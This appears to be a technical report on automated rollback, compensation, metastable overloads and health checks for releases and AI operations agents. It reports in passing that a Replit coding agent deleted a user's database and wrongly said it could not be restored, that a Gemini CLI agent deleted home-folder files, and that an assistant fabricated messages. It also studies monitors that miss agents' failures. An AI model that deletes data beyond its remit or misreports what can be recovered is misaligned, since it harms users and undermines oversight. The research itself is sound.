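These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because companies rarely write publicly about changes that their software reversed without trouble. AWS, for example, commits to publishing a summary only when an incident has a broad and significant impact on customers. If automatic rollback stops a bad release after ten minutes, with 2% of requests affected, the company has no reason to publish one.

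The reports on these six incidents contain little information about how many changes each company made, so they can't be used to calculate how often the loop fails. If one company makes 1,000 changes a year and another makes a million, and each has one disaster, the first company's loop fails a thousand times as often per change, but the two incident reports could be identical. CrowdStrike mentions the four earlier rules that worked, and OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Google does not say how many earlier changes to Service Control passed through its stages safely. The six incidents also can't show which step fails most often, because each was chosen as an example of a different step.

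The proposed remedies have a similar weakness. After an outage, it is easy to name a check that would have caught it, but the reports don't include how many good changes that check would have blocked, or how many other systems lack it and have never had trouble. For some of these incidents, the argument for the check is still strong, as with loading CrowdStrike's file on one computer.

Most of the accounts also come from organisations with something to defend. Google, OpenAI, AWS and CrowdStrike each investigated themselves, and Railway's article promotes the company's own tools for AI agents. The SEC was independent of Knight, but it was bringing a case against the firm. PocketOS is the only incident here with accounts from two opposing sides, which differ on whether the backups still existed and what the token could do.

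AWS turned its automatic response back on the same afternoon, which suggests that its engineers expect it to help more often than it harms. They may well be right, because a load balancer that kept sending requests to broken machines would cause errors on ordinary days too. To test that judgement, an outsider would need to know how often the response removed broken machines, but AWS's summary covers only the day it removed working ones.

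## Harm that remains after a rollback

A rollback can restore the recorded state exactly and still leave people worse off. Suppose a new version of the shop's checkout charges some cards twice. The duplicate payments cause errors, so a health check fails and the loop restores the old version after ten minutes. This stops the double charges, but 300 customers have already paid twice. Even the exact undo that the STRATUS proof assumes would not return their money, because the payments are in the banks' systems, not the shop's.

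### Effects that have left the system

Rubrik, a security and AI company, sells a tool that takes snapshots of a company's systems and can reverse an AI agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. But Devvret Rishi, who runs its AI business, warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. His warning is more credible because it runs against his interest in selling the tool.

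The shop can prevent some of this harm by delaying actions such as sending e-mails and collecting payments until the observation window closes. Few customers would mind if their confirmation e-mail arrived five minutes late. Card payments often have two stages, first reserving the money and later collecting it. If the shop collects only after the window closes, it can cancel reservations made under a bad release instead of refunding customers. The delay doesn't help with faults that appear after the window, and some messages, such as login codes, are useless if they arrive late.

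Once a faulty release has affected customers, the shop needs to know which ones. A rollback can destroy that information, because restoring an old copy of the database removes the records of the double charges. The rollback loop should therefore save the faulty state before replacing it. If each order also includes the version number of the program that handled it, an engineer can use a single query to list the orders that need checking.

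### Valid changes made since the saved state

The older the saved state, the more good data a full restore removes, as car rental companies found when PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe an e-mail system that can go back in time without losing what its users did in between. In one of their examples, an administrator sets up a spam filter incorrectly and the system loses legitimate mail. A backup from before the mistake would not contain any of the mail that has arrived since. Their system handles this in three steps:

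1. **Rewind:** It restores everything in permanent storage, from the operating system to the mailboxes, to a point before the damage.
2. **Repair:** The administrator corrects the filter, or makes any other change that seems necessary.
3. **Replay:** The system repeats, on the repaired version, the deliveries and user requests that it had received since that point.

To make the replay possible, a program between the users and the e-mail service records each request that changes data or shows it to someone. The record, which Brown and Patterson call a verb, describes what the user wanted rather than what the system did. For a deletion, it contains the instruction to delete and the message's unique name. If the system recorded the resulting data instead, the replay would copy the filter's mistakes back over the repair.

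The rewind restores the stored data directly, without trying to interpret it. This is safer than reversing a faulty program's actions one by one, which could miss damage that nobody expected.

The replay can change things that users have already seen. A message that someone read yesterday might disappear or look different today because the filter has been corrected. Brown and Patterson's system tracks such inconsistencies and compensates for them. If nobody had seen the message, the system can change it freely, because the repair was meant to correct it. The system also records requests that only display data, so that it can determine what users have seen.

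Brown and Patterson report that recording requests slowed their prototype only slightly, and that one disk could hold days or weeks of the log. However, they built the prototype for a single e-mail store, where users send a limited set of well-defined requests. They expect services that share data across several machines to need more sophisticated methods.

Replaying the shop's orders would be harder still. If the repair corrects a price, a replayed order may cost more than the customer agreed to pay. The replay must also not send payment requests to the bank again. It would have to treat the original payments as fixed and compensate for any that turn out to be wrong.

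### Data that the old version misreads

A new version may store data in a format that the old version misreads. Suppose the old checkout program stores prices in dollars, as 19.99, and the new one stores them in cents, as 1999. A fault elsewhere in the new version triggers a rollback. The old program then reads an unpaid order with a price of 1999 and charges the customer $1,999 instead of $19.99. The rollback causes this overcharge, and a check on error rates would miss it because the payment succeeds.

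Converting the data back would fix this, but only if somebody wrote and tested the reverse conversion beforehand. Some conversions also can't be reversed exactly. For example, if the new version joins first and last names into one field, software can't reliably separate them.

The shop can avoid the problem by splitting the change into two releases. The first release can read both the old price field and a new one in cents, but still writes only the old field. Once it has run without trouble for a while, the second release starts writing the new field. If the second release fails, the loop returns to a version that can read everything in the database. This requires an extra release and an extra wait, and the shop can no longer safely go back to versions older than the first release.

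### Compensation and sagas

For effects that nobody can reverse, the alternative is compensation. A saga applies it to a whole process. It is a sequence of steps, each with an offsetting step prepared in advance. A purchase in the shop could look like this:

| Step | Offsetting step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Order:** the shop reserves its last pair of boots | Release the boots | Another customer saw "sold out" and left |
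| **Pay:** the shop charges the card | Refund the money | The customer went without the money for several days |
| **Ship:** a courier collects the parcel | Ask for the boots back and pay the postage | The boots come back late, worn or not at all |

The software records each step as it finishes. If a step fails, the software runs the offsetting steps for those already finished, starting with the most recent. If the courier rejects the address, the shop refunds the money and then releases the boots. If the payment fails, it only has to release the boots. If the shop discovers after shipping that it sold the boots at the wrong price, it may need all three offsetting steps.

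Shipping is the last step because it is the hardest to offset. If the shop shipped before charging, it would have to try to get a parcel back each time a card was rejected.

Unlike a rollback, a saga never returns to the old state. The customer's bank statement shows both a payment and a refund, and other people may have acted on what they saw in between. Offsetting steps can fail, for example because the customer has closed the account. The software then has to retry the step, and a person has to take over if the step keeps failing.

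Retrying also risks repeating an action that already succeeded. Suppose the software sends a refund and crashes before recording it. After restarting, it finds no record and sends the refund again. To prevent this, each refund needs a unique number, and the payment company must ignore a second request with the same number. Engineers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

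Compensation also makes false alarms more harmful. Rolling back a harmless release loses the team some time, but if the loop also cancels every order that the release handled, hundreds of customers lose valid purchases. A failed health check is therefore a good reason to stop a release, but the shop should review each order before compensating for it.

Changes made by an operations agent are harder to plan a rollback for, because nobody knows in advance which actions it will choose. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests in the IT Brew article that agents should leave critical changes to fixed scripts. Such a script can write an "undo file" that contains the original state or the exact reverse operation. This would work for disabling an account, but no operation can reverse an e-mail that somebody has read.

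### How recovery tools for AI agents worked in practice

Compensation is common in research on AI agents and nearly absent from the tools that people use, according to Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*. The study examined public evidence about 50 systems. Of these, 26 were coding tools that run an AI model in a loop and carry out its commands on the user's machine, and 12 were open-source platforms for long-running agents. The other 12 were research systems. For each one, Hapuarachchi looked for evidence of eight recovery mechanisms:

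| Mechanism | Tools and platforms with a report of real use (of 38) | Research systems that measured it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Resume from a saved checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Retry or time limit | 20 | 2 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 6 |
| Compensation for outside effects | 0 | 3 |
| Automatic check of the agent's work | 7 | 6 |
| Approval or interruption by a person | 22 | 2 |
| Sandbox (a closed-off area for the agent's commands) | 12 | 0 |
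| Logs usable for recovery | 25 | 2 |

The first column adds up to 128 reports. The user's work recovered fully in 19 of them and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Rollback led to a full recovery in only 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in 1 of 27. Some users could resume only after deleting leftover lock files by hand, and others got their session back without its settings.

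Two of the rollbacks went wrong in opposite ways, one by undoing too much and the other by undoing too little. A user of the coding tool Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost their own work, which they had not yet saved to the project's version history. A user of Kilo Code found that its revert function undid the main agent's changes but not those of the sub-agents it had started. A health check that tested only for the main agent's bad edit would have passed after either undo.

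Logs did better than the mechanisms that restore a saved state. Seven of the 25 reports describe a full recovery and none describes an outright failure, because the record let a person work out what had happened and repair the damage. Human approval had 7 full recoveries and 9 failures. One user of Google's Gemini CLI chose "allow always" for a stuck installation, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files in their home folders.

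No tool or platform offered a way to compensate for what an agent had done in outside systems. Langflow and Letta had something similar, but it only cleans up their own records when a later step fails. The research systems offer stronger guarantees. Hapuarachchi counted 56 recovery guarantees among them, 12 with a formal definition or proof, but found no evidence for any of them beyond benchmarks and other measurements by researchers.

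Hapuarachchi warns that these figures are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users came from GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something breaks. The study also counts at most one report for each mechanism in each tool, so a function that thousands of people use has the same weight as one that hardly anyone uses.

Successful recoveries sometimes become public. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and then told him it could not be restored. According to IT Brew, Replit's checkpoints did reverse the deletion. A user who believed the agent might not have tried to restore the database.

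Two AI systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also did the first coding for Hapuarachchi's study. They graded the evidence separately and agreed on 298 of the 400 combinations of system and mechanism. AI agents then resolved the disagreements. Hapuarachchi checked every final grade and outcome against the sources, but no second person did so independently. Hapuarachchi had also helped write one of the 12 research systems, which offers compensation, although the study used only public sources to grade it.

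The finding that no tool offers compensation is more reliable than the outcome counts, because it does not depend on who files complaints. However, a limited search could have missed a tool that offers it.

### Overload that continues without its cause

Sometimes a rollback removes the cause of an outage and the service stays down. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, study overloads that sustain themselves after their trigger has gone. (This is a different group from the one that studied gray failure.) In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700:

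1. Other work on the same machines temporarily cuts the service's capacity to 600 requests a second.
2. Requests start to time out, so the programs that sent them try again. The load doubles to 1,400.
3. The other work ends and capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400.

The overload continues after the rollback because the service spends much of its time on requests whose senders have already stopped waiting for a reply. Those senders try again, which keeps the queue full.

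If a bad release had caused the loss of capacity, a rollback would bring the system only to the third step. The health check would still fail, and the loop might wrongly rule out the release as the cause. Engineers have to reduce the load to end the overload. If programs send each request at most twice, total load stays below 1,000 requests per second as long as fewer than 500 new ones arrive each second. The engineers would therefore have to turn away more than 200 of the usual 700 for a while, even though the service can normally handle all of them.

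Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 such failures. With one more from inside Twitter, they had 22 cases from 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and AWS. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45% of the public cases, and sudden rises in load about 35%. In more than half of them, retries kept the overload going. The outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

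Engineers directly reduced the load in more than 55% of the study's public cases. The study lists a rollback of settings as a remedy in three cases, and each time engineers also did something else. In April 2011, for example, a change to network settings at AWS led to an outage of nearly 67 hours. Engineers reversed the change, reduced the load, added capacity and changed the system's policies.

Like the incidents in the previous section, these cases are not a random sample, and some reports had too little detail for the researchers to be certain that the overload had sustained itself. But the cases do show that the problem recurs in large outages. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were of this kind.

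A rollback can also trigger such an overload. In another of the study's examples, a database can handle 300 requests a second, but a cache answers 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000. If a rollback restarts the cache and empties it, all 3,000 requests may reach the database, ten times what it can handle.

Tests before a release may not reveal the risk of a metastable failure. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues consider it infeasible to find this risk by testing alone, because there are too many combinations of conditions to try unless engineers first narrow them down.

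### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On November 12 and 13, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations, could not open their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. The rollback came too late, servers were overloaded again whenever they returned to service, and there was uncertainty about unfinished work. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers, which receive users' connections. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: some servers were out of service, Microsoft Teams had moved its traffic onto the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak.

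Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, in a fix for these servers, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, wrote in a post quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* that load tests had missed it because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The fault was worse on newer machines with more cores.

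The failure spread because software sent users of any unresponsive server to the others, a safeguard that normally helps. Nearly 14% of capacity was already missing, so each remaining server had about 16% more work than usual even before the extra Teams traffic. Each further failure added to the load on the rest. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the damage, but a separate problem prevented them from working.

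According to Lamanna, Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that returned the faulty code to its earlier state. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers then took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to use.

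During a large Microsoft 365 outage, waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed servers that came back, so they failed again. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026) reports that Microsoft limited the traffic and restored it in stages, checking at each stage that the servers were stable. The repeated failures resemble a metastable failure, but this is not a pure case, because the defect remained until engineers removed it.

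Microsoft put the end of the impact at 16:10 UTC on November 13 and declared the incident resolved at 04:15 the next morning, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the final report. Customers could not tell from either time which of their messages and transactions had gone through.

E-mail was the simplest part because Microsoft had kept undelivered messages in a queue. It normally tries to deliver them for 24 hours before telling the sender that delivery has failed, but it extended this to 48 hours during the outage. Some messages still expired before delivery. Clubic's *Après la panne d'Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais* points out that Microsoft concedes this in the final report, a few pages after an opening assurance that no e-mail was lost. The expired messages were addressed to personal Outlook.com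 mailboxes that nobody had used for more than 30 days. The senders received notices, but Microsoft does not say how many messages expired. It found no lost business e-mail.

Customers had to check their own work separately. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* gives several examples. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payments and applications closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checks. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for the two days because lawyers could not reliably receive the e-mailed codes they needed to file documents. A health check on Microsoft's servers could not have shown whether a particular lawyer had filed on time.

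PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) advises companies to compare important transactions with the messages that should have accompanied them. It also warns that rerunning automated tasks without checking their status could create duplicates. The advice is precautionary, and the article gives no evidence that many companies had such problems.

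Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example of an AI agent making this mistake. A hospital's purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before the connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's saved state still shows the order as unconfirmed. If the agent sends it again, the hospital may receive and pay for two shipments. If it stops all unfinished work, supplies that the hospital urgently needs may arrive late.

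A unique order number would let the supplier recognise the second request as a repeat, as with the refunds in a saga. This works only if the supplier keeps the numbers long enough and the agent reuses the same number. Otherwise, somebody has to ask the supplier what it received.

Rolling back the agent itself can create the same danger without an outage. If software restores the agent's memory to a point before it placed the order, the agent has no record of it and may place it again under a new number. The list of orders, payments and messages therefore has to be stored where the rollback does not change it, and the agent has to read it before resuming work.

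## Trials of wider checks and limits on action

Compensation and replay repair harm after it has happened. To prevent more harm, researchers have tested wider health checks that cover harms the usual metrics miss, and limits on what an operations agent may do without a person's approval. Most of the trials ran on test systems, and each measured harm differently.

### Checks made from existing tests

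A program's tests cover many of its guarantees, but they normally run before a release, on made-up data. Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, present T2C, a tool that turns such tests into checks for the live system. It analyses a test's code and replaces specific names and values with general ones. For example, a ZooKeeper test might create one temporary entry, end the session and confirm that the entry has disappeared. The live check applies the same rule to every temporary entry. T2C derived tens to hundreds of checks for each of four widely used systems, and these detected 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers had reproduced.

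Generalising a test correctly is difficult. Suppose a test adds the number 1 to a list and confirms that the list's length is 1. If a tool generalises this to a rule that the length must equal the value added, rather than the number of items, the resulting check will raise a false alarm when somebody adds a 5.

FlyCatcher, the later tool by Souza and colleagues, uses a language model to work out what each value means. It proceeds in three steps:

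1. The model marks the calls in a test that change stored data.
2. It writes a check that runs after each of those calls. The check keeps its own record of what the data should be and compares this with the actual data. At this step the model sees tests but not the code they test, so that it does not copy a bug into the check.
3. FlyCatcher runs the check alongside other tests that the program is known to pass. If the check raises an alarm, the model receives the error message and revises it.

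Souza and colleagues applied FlyCatcher to 400 tests, 100 each from ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. With Claude Sonnet 4, it produced 334 checks, and 300 of them raised no alarm when the system's whole test suite ran. Without the error messages in step 3, only 48 checks would have passed. On the same 400 tests, T2C produced 88 checks that passed the whole suite. The paper puts FlyCatcher's advantage at 2.6 times, which matches its results with the weaker model GPT-4o (231 against 88). With Claude Sonnet 4, the advantage is 3.4 times. Each check cost about $0.60 to generate.

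A check that passes the test suite raises no false alarms in those tests, but it may still miss faults. To measure how many faults the checks catch, the researchers deliberately introduced small errors into ZooKeeper's code. The ordinary tests executed 3,366 of these errors and caught 1,544. With 80 FlyCatcher checks switched on, the same tests caught 26 of the remaining 1,822, or 1.4%.

That figure somewhat understates how well the checks did. Of 30 missed errors that the researchers inspected, 18 did not change what the program did, and the other 12 mattered only in situations the tests never created. If the same proportions hold for all the misses, the checks caught about 3.5% of the real faults the tests had let through. Live traffic creates more varied situations than tests do, so the share could be higher in production. T2C's 15 of 20 came from an easier trial, because the researchers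 had already reproduced the failures and knew the faulty code would run. T2C caught 5 of the 26 errors that FlyCatcher caught, but the researchers did not run it on the 1,796 that FlyCatcher missed, so it is unknown whether T2C would have caught any of those.

To measure false alarms, Souza and colleagues ran ZooKeeper and Cassandra on five machines while a test program disturbed the network every ten seconds. In ZooKeeper, 169 of about 5.5 million calls to the checks failed (0.003%), and in Cassandra, none of 37,600 did. More than half of the checks never ran during this trial.

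Even a tiny failure rate per call matters, because a rollback loop reacts to individual failed checks rather than to an average. Each ZooKeeper check ran for five minutes. If all 80 ran together and failed as often as they did separately, there would be 169 failures in a single five-minute observation window. The failures may all come from a few bad checks, which the owners could remove. Until then, a loop that rolled back after any failure would probably never commit.

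The checks also slowed ZooKeeper by 2.7%, Cassandra by 17.3% and HBase by 40.3% on the test files they came from. Souza and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits, since most of a system's work would not trigger a check. Oathkeeper, an earlier tool from Lou and colleagues' 2022 study of silent failures, derives its rules from past failures and adds only 1.27% overhead.

Neither FlyCatcher nor T2C can protect a guarantee that no test covers. In the 2022 study, developers had a test for the broken guarantee in 73% of the silent failures, so in about a quarter of them the tools would have had no test to convert. FlyCatcher's checks also run only when the program calls the functions they are attached to. Suppose the shop attaches the rule "every order gets an invoice" to the function that sends invoices. If invoicing loses its database connections, that function may never finish a call,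 so the check has nothing to compare. The shop would have to attach the rule to something that keeps running, such as an hourly count of orders and invoices.

### Checks that agents write for themselves

The same gap appeared in an experiment in which AI agents wrote the checks. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs that carry out a task without consulting a model at every step. The agents improved the programs over several rounds until the programs scored well. Some programs also contained checks that the agents had been told to write, which tested whatever the program relied on. The researchers then changed the conditions, for example by altering what an action did or delaying some of the data, and counted how often the checks raised an alarm.

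One of the five tasks was to add and remove copies of a simulated service as demand changed. Another, AppWorld, was to compile a daily report from several applications, and the other three were computer games. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its normal performance. The table shows the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by a rule on the outcome | Missed by a general monitor | Working programs on which the general monitor raised an alarm |
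|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Running a service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax (game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's count of successes falls below half its usual average. It missed few failures and raised an alarm on at most 11% of the programs that still worked under changed conditions. But it needs an outcome that the program can read while it runs. AppWorld provides no such outcome, because the program can't check whether its report is right.

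The general monitor learns the usual range of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when any of them leaves its range. It caught most failures in three tasks, but it reacted to almost any change, harmful or not. In AppWorld it missed most failures because the changes affected formats and identities that it did not record. In Craftax it raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed, which made it useless there. A rollback loop built on this monitor would reverse many good repairs, since repairs are also changes.

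One Seaquest program shows why the agents' own checks failed. In the game, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, and the check tested whether the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. The researchers changed the game so that the divers swam away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never ran, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

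Better coverage removed most of the misses. When Cao and colleagues left the programs as they were and added checks on 32 randomly chosen statistics, 4% of failures went unnoticed in Seaquest, 15% in Kangaroo and 4% in the service task. Too much coverage can cause false alarms. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged games.

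Changing the instructions worked better. The researchers added one paragraph explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back. Codex's misses then fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. In Seaquest, every new program checked that rescues kept happening, and in AppWorld the programs compared answers from separate requests. Three openly available models did not improve in the same way and still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld. Adding such a paragraph takes little effort for anyone who lets an agent choose its own health checks, but its effect depends heavily on the model.

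Missed alarms did avoidable harm because the agents could usually have repaired the fault. In the service task, 37 failures raised no alarm, and Codex repaired all of them when the researchers called it, without being told what had changed. Over a simulated ten days with a harmful change, the programs delivered 37% of their normal value if the agent was never called, 56% if their own checks triggered it and 83% if the general monitor did. A perfect repairer would have added only three percentage points to the 56%, because it would not have been called in time.

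The general monitor called the agent in 83% of all service deployments, including those with harmless changes, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks. It was still the better choice unless each call lost the equivalent of 3.7 days of the service's work. A false alarm may lose less than that at a shop that calls an agent to investigate, but not at one that rolls back and cancels orders.

The estimates for the service task are uncertain because they come from only four Codex programs. The 95% interval for the 64% estimate runs from 29% to 92%. A health check after a repair is meant to detect harm that the repair caused, but this experiment changed a program's surroundings and left the program as it was. Rolling back the program would therefore not have helped.

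### A program that reads messages as a user would

Most silent failures in the personal assistant described among the field studies were noticed only because a person read its messages. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports an attempt to automate part of that reading.

The software, called the observer, reads the assistant's messages every morning and can't change anything. It uses five fixed rules to check for signs of past fabrications, such as an error code in the middle of a digest, a blog post cited as proof, or the same filler sentence three times. If a rule fires, a language model judges the message. The model has to quote its evidence word for word, and the software discards any quotation that does not appear in the message.

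| Test on stored messages | Result |
|---|---|
| Fabrications of the kinds that the rules were built on | 6 of 6 caught |
| Fabrications of other kinds | 0 of 4 caught by the rules |
| Genuine messages | 0 of 4 wrongly flagged |

The six successes are unsurprising because Wu based the rules on those incidents. Each of the six went undetected when the relevant rule was switched off, which shows that every rule has an effect. The four misses included an invented conference acceptance that was worded just like a true report. The offline test did not include the language model, but the model would not have seen the four missed messages in daily use either, because it runs only when a rule fires.

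The observer could not have detected most of the assistant's failures from the messages it reads. Of 24 incidents, 3 appeared fully in those messages and 5 appeared partly. The other 16, such as a failed backup, left no trace in them.

Wu set the conditions for giving the observer real influence, and the rules for judging it, before looking at the data. This practice, called pre-registration, makes it harder for a tool's builders to explain away bad results. On its first live run, before the trial period began, the observer wrongly flagged a repeated star rating. Wu corrected the rule, and the observer then raised no alarms for 26 days. It then gained the power to lower quality scores and alert a person, and it flagged nothing in the 12 days it was observed in that role.

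There were no alarms, so precision could not be calculated, and under the rules set in advance the result could not be called a success. Twelve days without an alarm rule out only false-alarm rates above about 22% a day, with 95% confidence. They are not evidence of how well the check catches real fabrications unless some occurred during those days.

On August 18, after the trial had ended, Wu noticed two wrong credibility labels in a nightly summary that the observer had missed. The model had invented one label and rated a social-media source too highly in the other. Wu added a sixth rule for such labels the same day, but by October 5 the observer had still not flagged anything in daily use. So it can spare a person from looking for the same mistakes every morning, but there is no evidence yet that it finds new ones.

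The observer itself had ten silent failures. It reported that a healthy document was cut off, when it had read only the first 2,000 characters. Its tests wrote invented results into its real records for about two months. The switch meant to give it influence was not connected, and after Wu connected it, the reports stated that the observer's findings affected the scores, but the scores did not change. Wu found the disconnected switch only because the plan required testing it before use. The same precaution would suit a rollback loop, because a disconnected trigger looks exactly like a long run of healthy releases.

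### A score for each repair before it runs

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which estimates the harm of a repair beforehand, whereas wider checks act after a change. A language model proposes several actions from a list of five types, and GuardedAct simulates each one on a simplified copy of the system, using the last five minutes of measurements. It then calculates the action's blast radius. For every service within three steps of the target, it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the fraction of the simulated time that the service would run badly, and adds up the results. A service runs badly if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

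The decision depends on this formula:

confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the action's blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions for this incident, and r is a fixed score for how easily that type of action can be undone. If confidence is at least 0.6, the action runs; otherwise it goes to a person.

A restart has r = 0.10. If its blast radius is half of Bmax, its confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person has to decide. Restoring an earlier configuration has r = 0.90. Even if it has the largest blast radius of all, its confidence is 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.90, and it runs. Solving the formula for 0.6 gives a limit for each type:

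| Action | r | Runs without a person if B / Bmax is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | No limit |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Drain (send no new traffic to a service) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.44 |

At this threshold, no amount of simulated damage would stop GuardedAct from restoring an old configuration. This is risky because restoring an earlier state can itself do harm, as it did at Knight Capital.

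A more serious weakness is that the formula uses only the ratio of B to Bmax. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 0.4 and the worst candidate has 1.0. The restart scores 0.64 and runs. If every blast radius doubles, to 0.8 and 2.0, the restart disturbs twice as much traffic but still scores 0.64. The gate can therefore rank the candidates for one incident but can't detect when all of them are dangerous.

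The score also depends on what else the model proposes. A restart that is the only candidate has B = Bmax and scores 0.10, so it goes to a person even if it would disturb almost nothing. If the model also proposes an action with ten times the blast radius, the same restart scores 0.91 and runs. Dividing by a fixed number would solve both problems. GuardedAct already labels each action as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents. These labels would provide a suitable scale, but the formula does not use them.

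Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a small social network running in 30 Pods. They injected five kinds of fault, including memory leaks and wrong settings, and ran 100 trials of each. They measured collateral damage as the share of previously unaffected services that ran badly after the repair.

| | Model acts freely | Fixed script | Model limited to the five types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
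| Recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The list of permitted actions alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage. It also made recovery faster and needed no human attention. The simulation and the gate accounted for the rest, but they required sending about one action in three to a person. The average of 61.4 seconds leaves an engineer hardly any time to read and consider a proposal, so it probably does not include a realistic wait for review.

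Operators can adjust the threshold. As it rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of actions sent to people increases from 5% to 80%, and recovery falls from 94% to 65%. The harm rate falls from 12% to below 2%, but the paper does not define this measure, and the harm rates at thresholds near 0.6 are lower than the 5.2% in the table.

The simulation covers only the next 60 seconds and models how services affect one another's speed and errors, but not their data. It would miss a slow memory leak or a lost record. It also relies on a complete map of which services depend on which. In the shop, checkout and invoicing share a database but don't call each other. If the map's links run from each service to those it calls, no path leads from checkout to invoicing, so invoicing's lost connections would add nothing to B.

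### Separate limits for each kind of risk

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, avoid the ratio. Their software calculates three numbers for each possible repair:

- **Blast radius:** the estimated effect on all services, averaged so that it lies between 0 and 1.
- **Irreversibility:** one minus the estimated chance that a rollback would succeed in time.
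- **Uncertainty:** how far five separately trained models disagree about the result.

Each number has its own limit, and the software rules out any repair that exceeds one. If every blast radius doubles, more repairs exceed the limit, as they should. A small blast radius can't make up for a repair being irreversible. If no repair is left, the software calls a person or waits for more evidence.

In one example, the payment service has lost part of its network, and the obvious repair is a restart. The software rejects the restart because its irreversibility is 0.59 and the limit is 0.55. Draining connections has an irreversibility of 0.12 and ends the incident in 52 seconds. GuardedAct gives draining a reversibility of 0.20, which corresponds to an irreversibility of 0.80. The two systems differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the scores depend a good deal on who calibrated them and on what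 data.

The software learned from records of past repairs, because trying out risky actions on a live system could cause the kind of harm the software was meant to prevent. The records came from Train Ticket, a test application with 41 services, into which the researchers had injected 11 kinds of fault. They contained 8,320 decisions made by a simulated operator, which was programmed to make some bad choices. The researchers kept 15% of the decisions for the final test.

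The share of false remediations, meaning repairs that failed or made things worse, was 11.2% with the software and 18.3% with a fixed script. The success rate was 78.6% with the software and 76.1% with the script, and the software's recovery was about 9% faster. The software sent 36.5% of decisions to a person, and its success rate includes the incidents that people resolved.

Dai and colleagues do not say what the 11.2% is a share of, so it is unclear how much safer the software's own repairs were. If it is a share of all decisions, as their definition of the permitted rate suggests, the software made at most 63.5 repairs per 100 decisions and 11.2 of them were false. That is at least 17.6% of its repairs, compared with 18.3% for the script, which always acted. On that reading, most of the improvement came from acting less often. The method still beats others that call people equally often.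 When each called people about 34% of the time, it had 11.4% false remediations and the best alternative had 13.8%.

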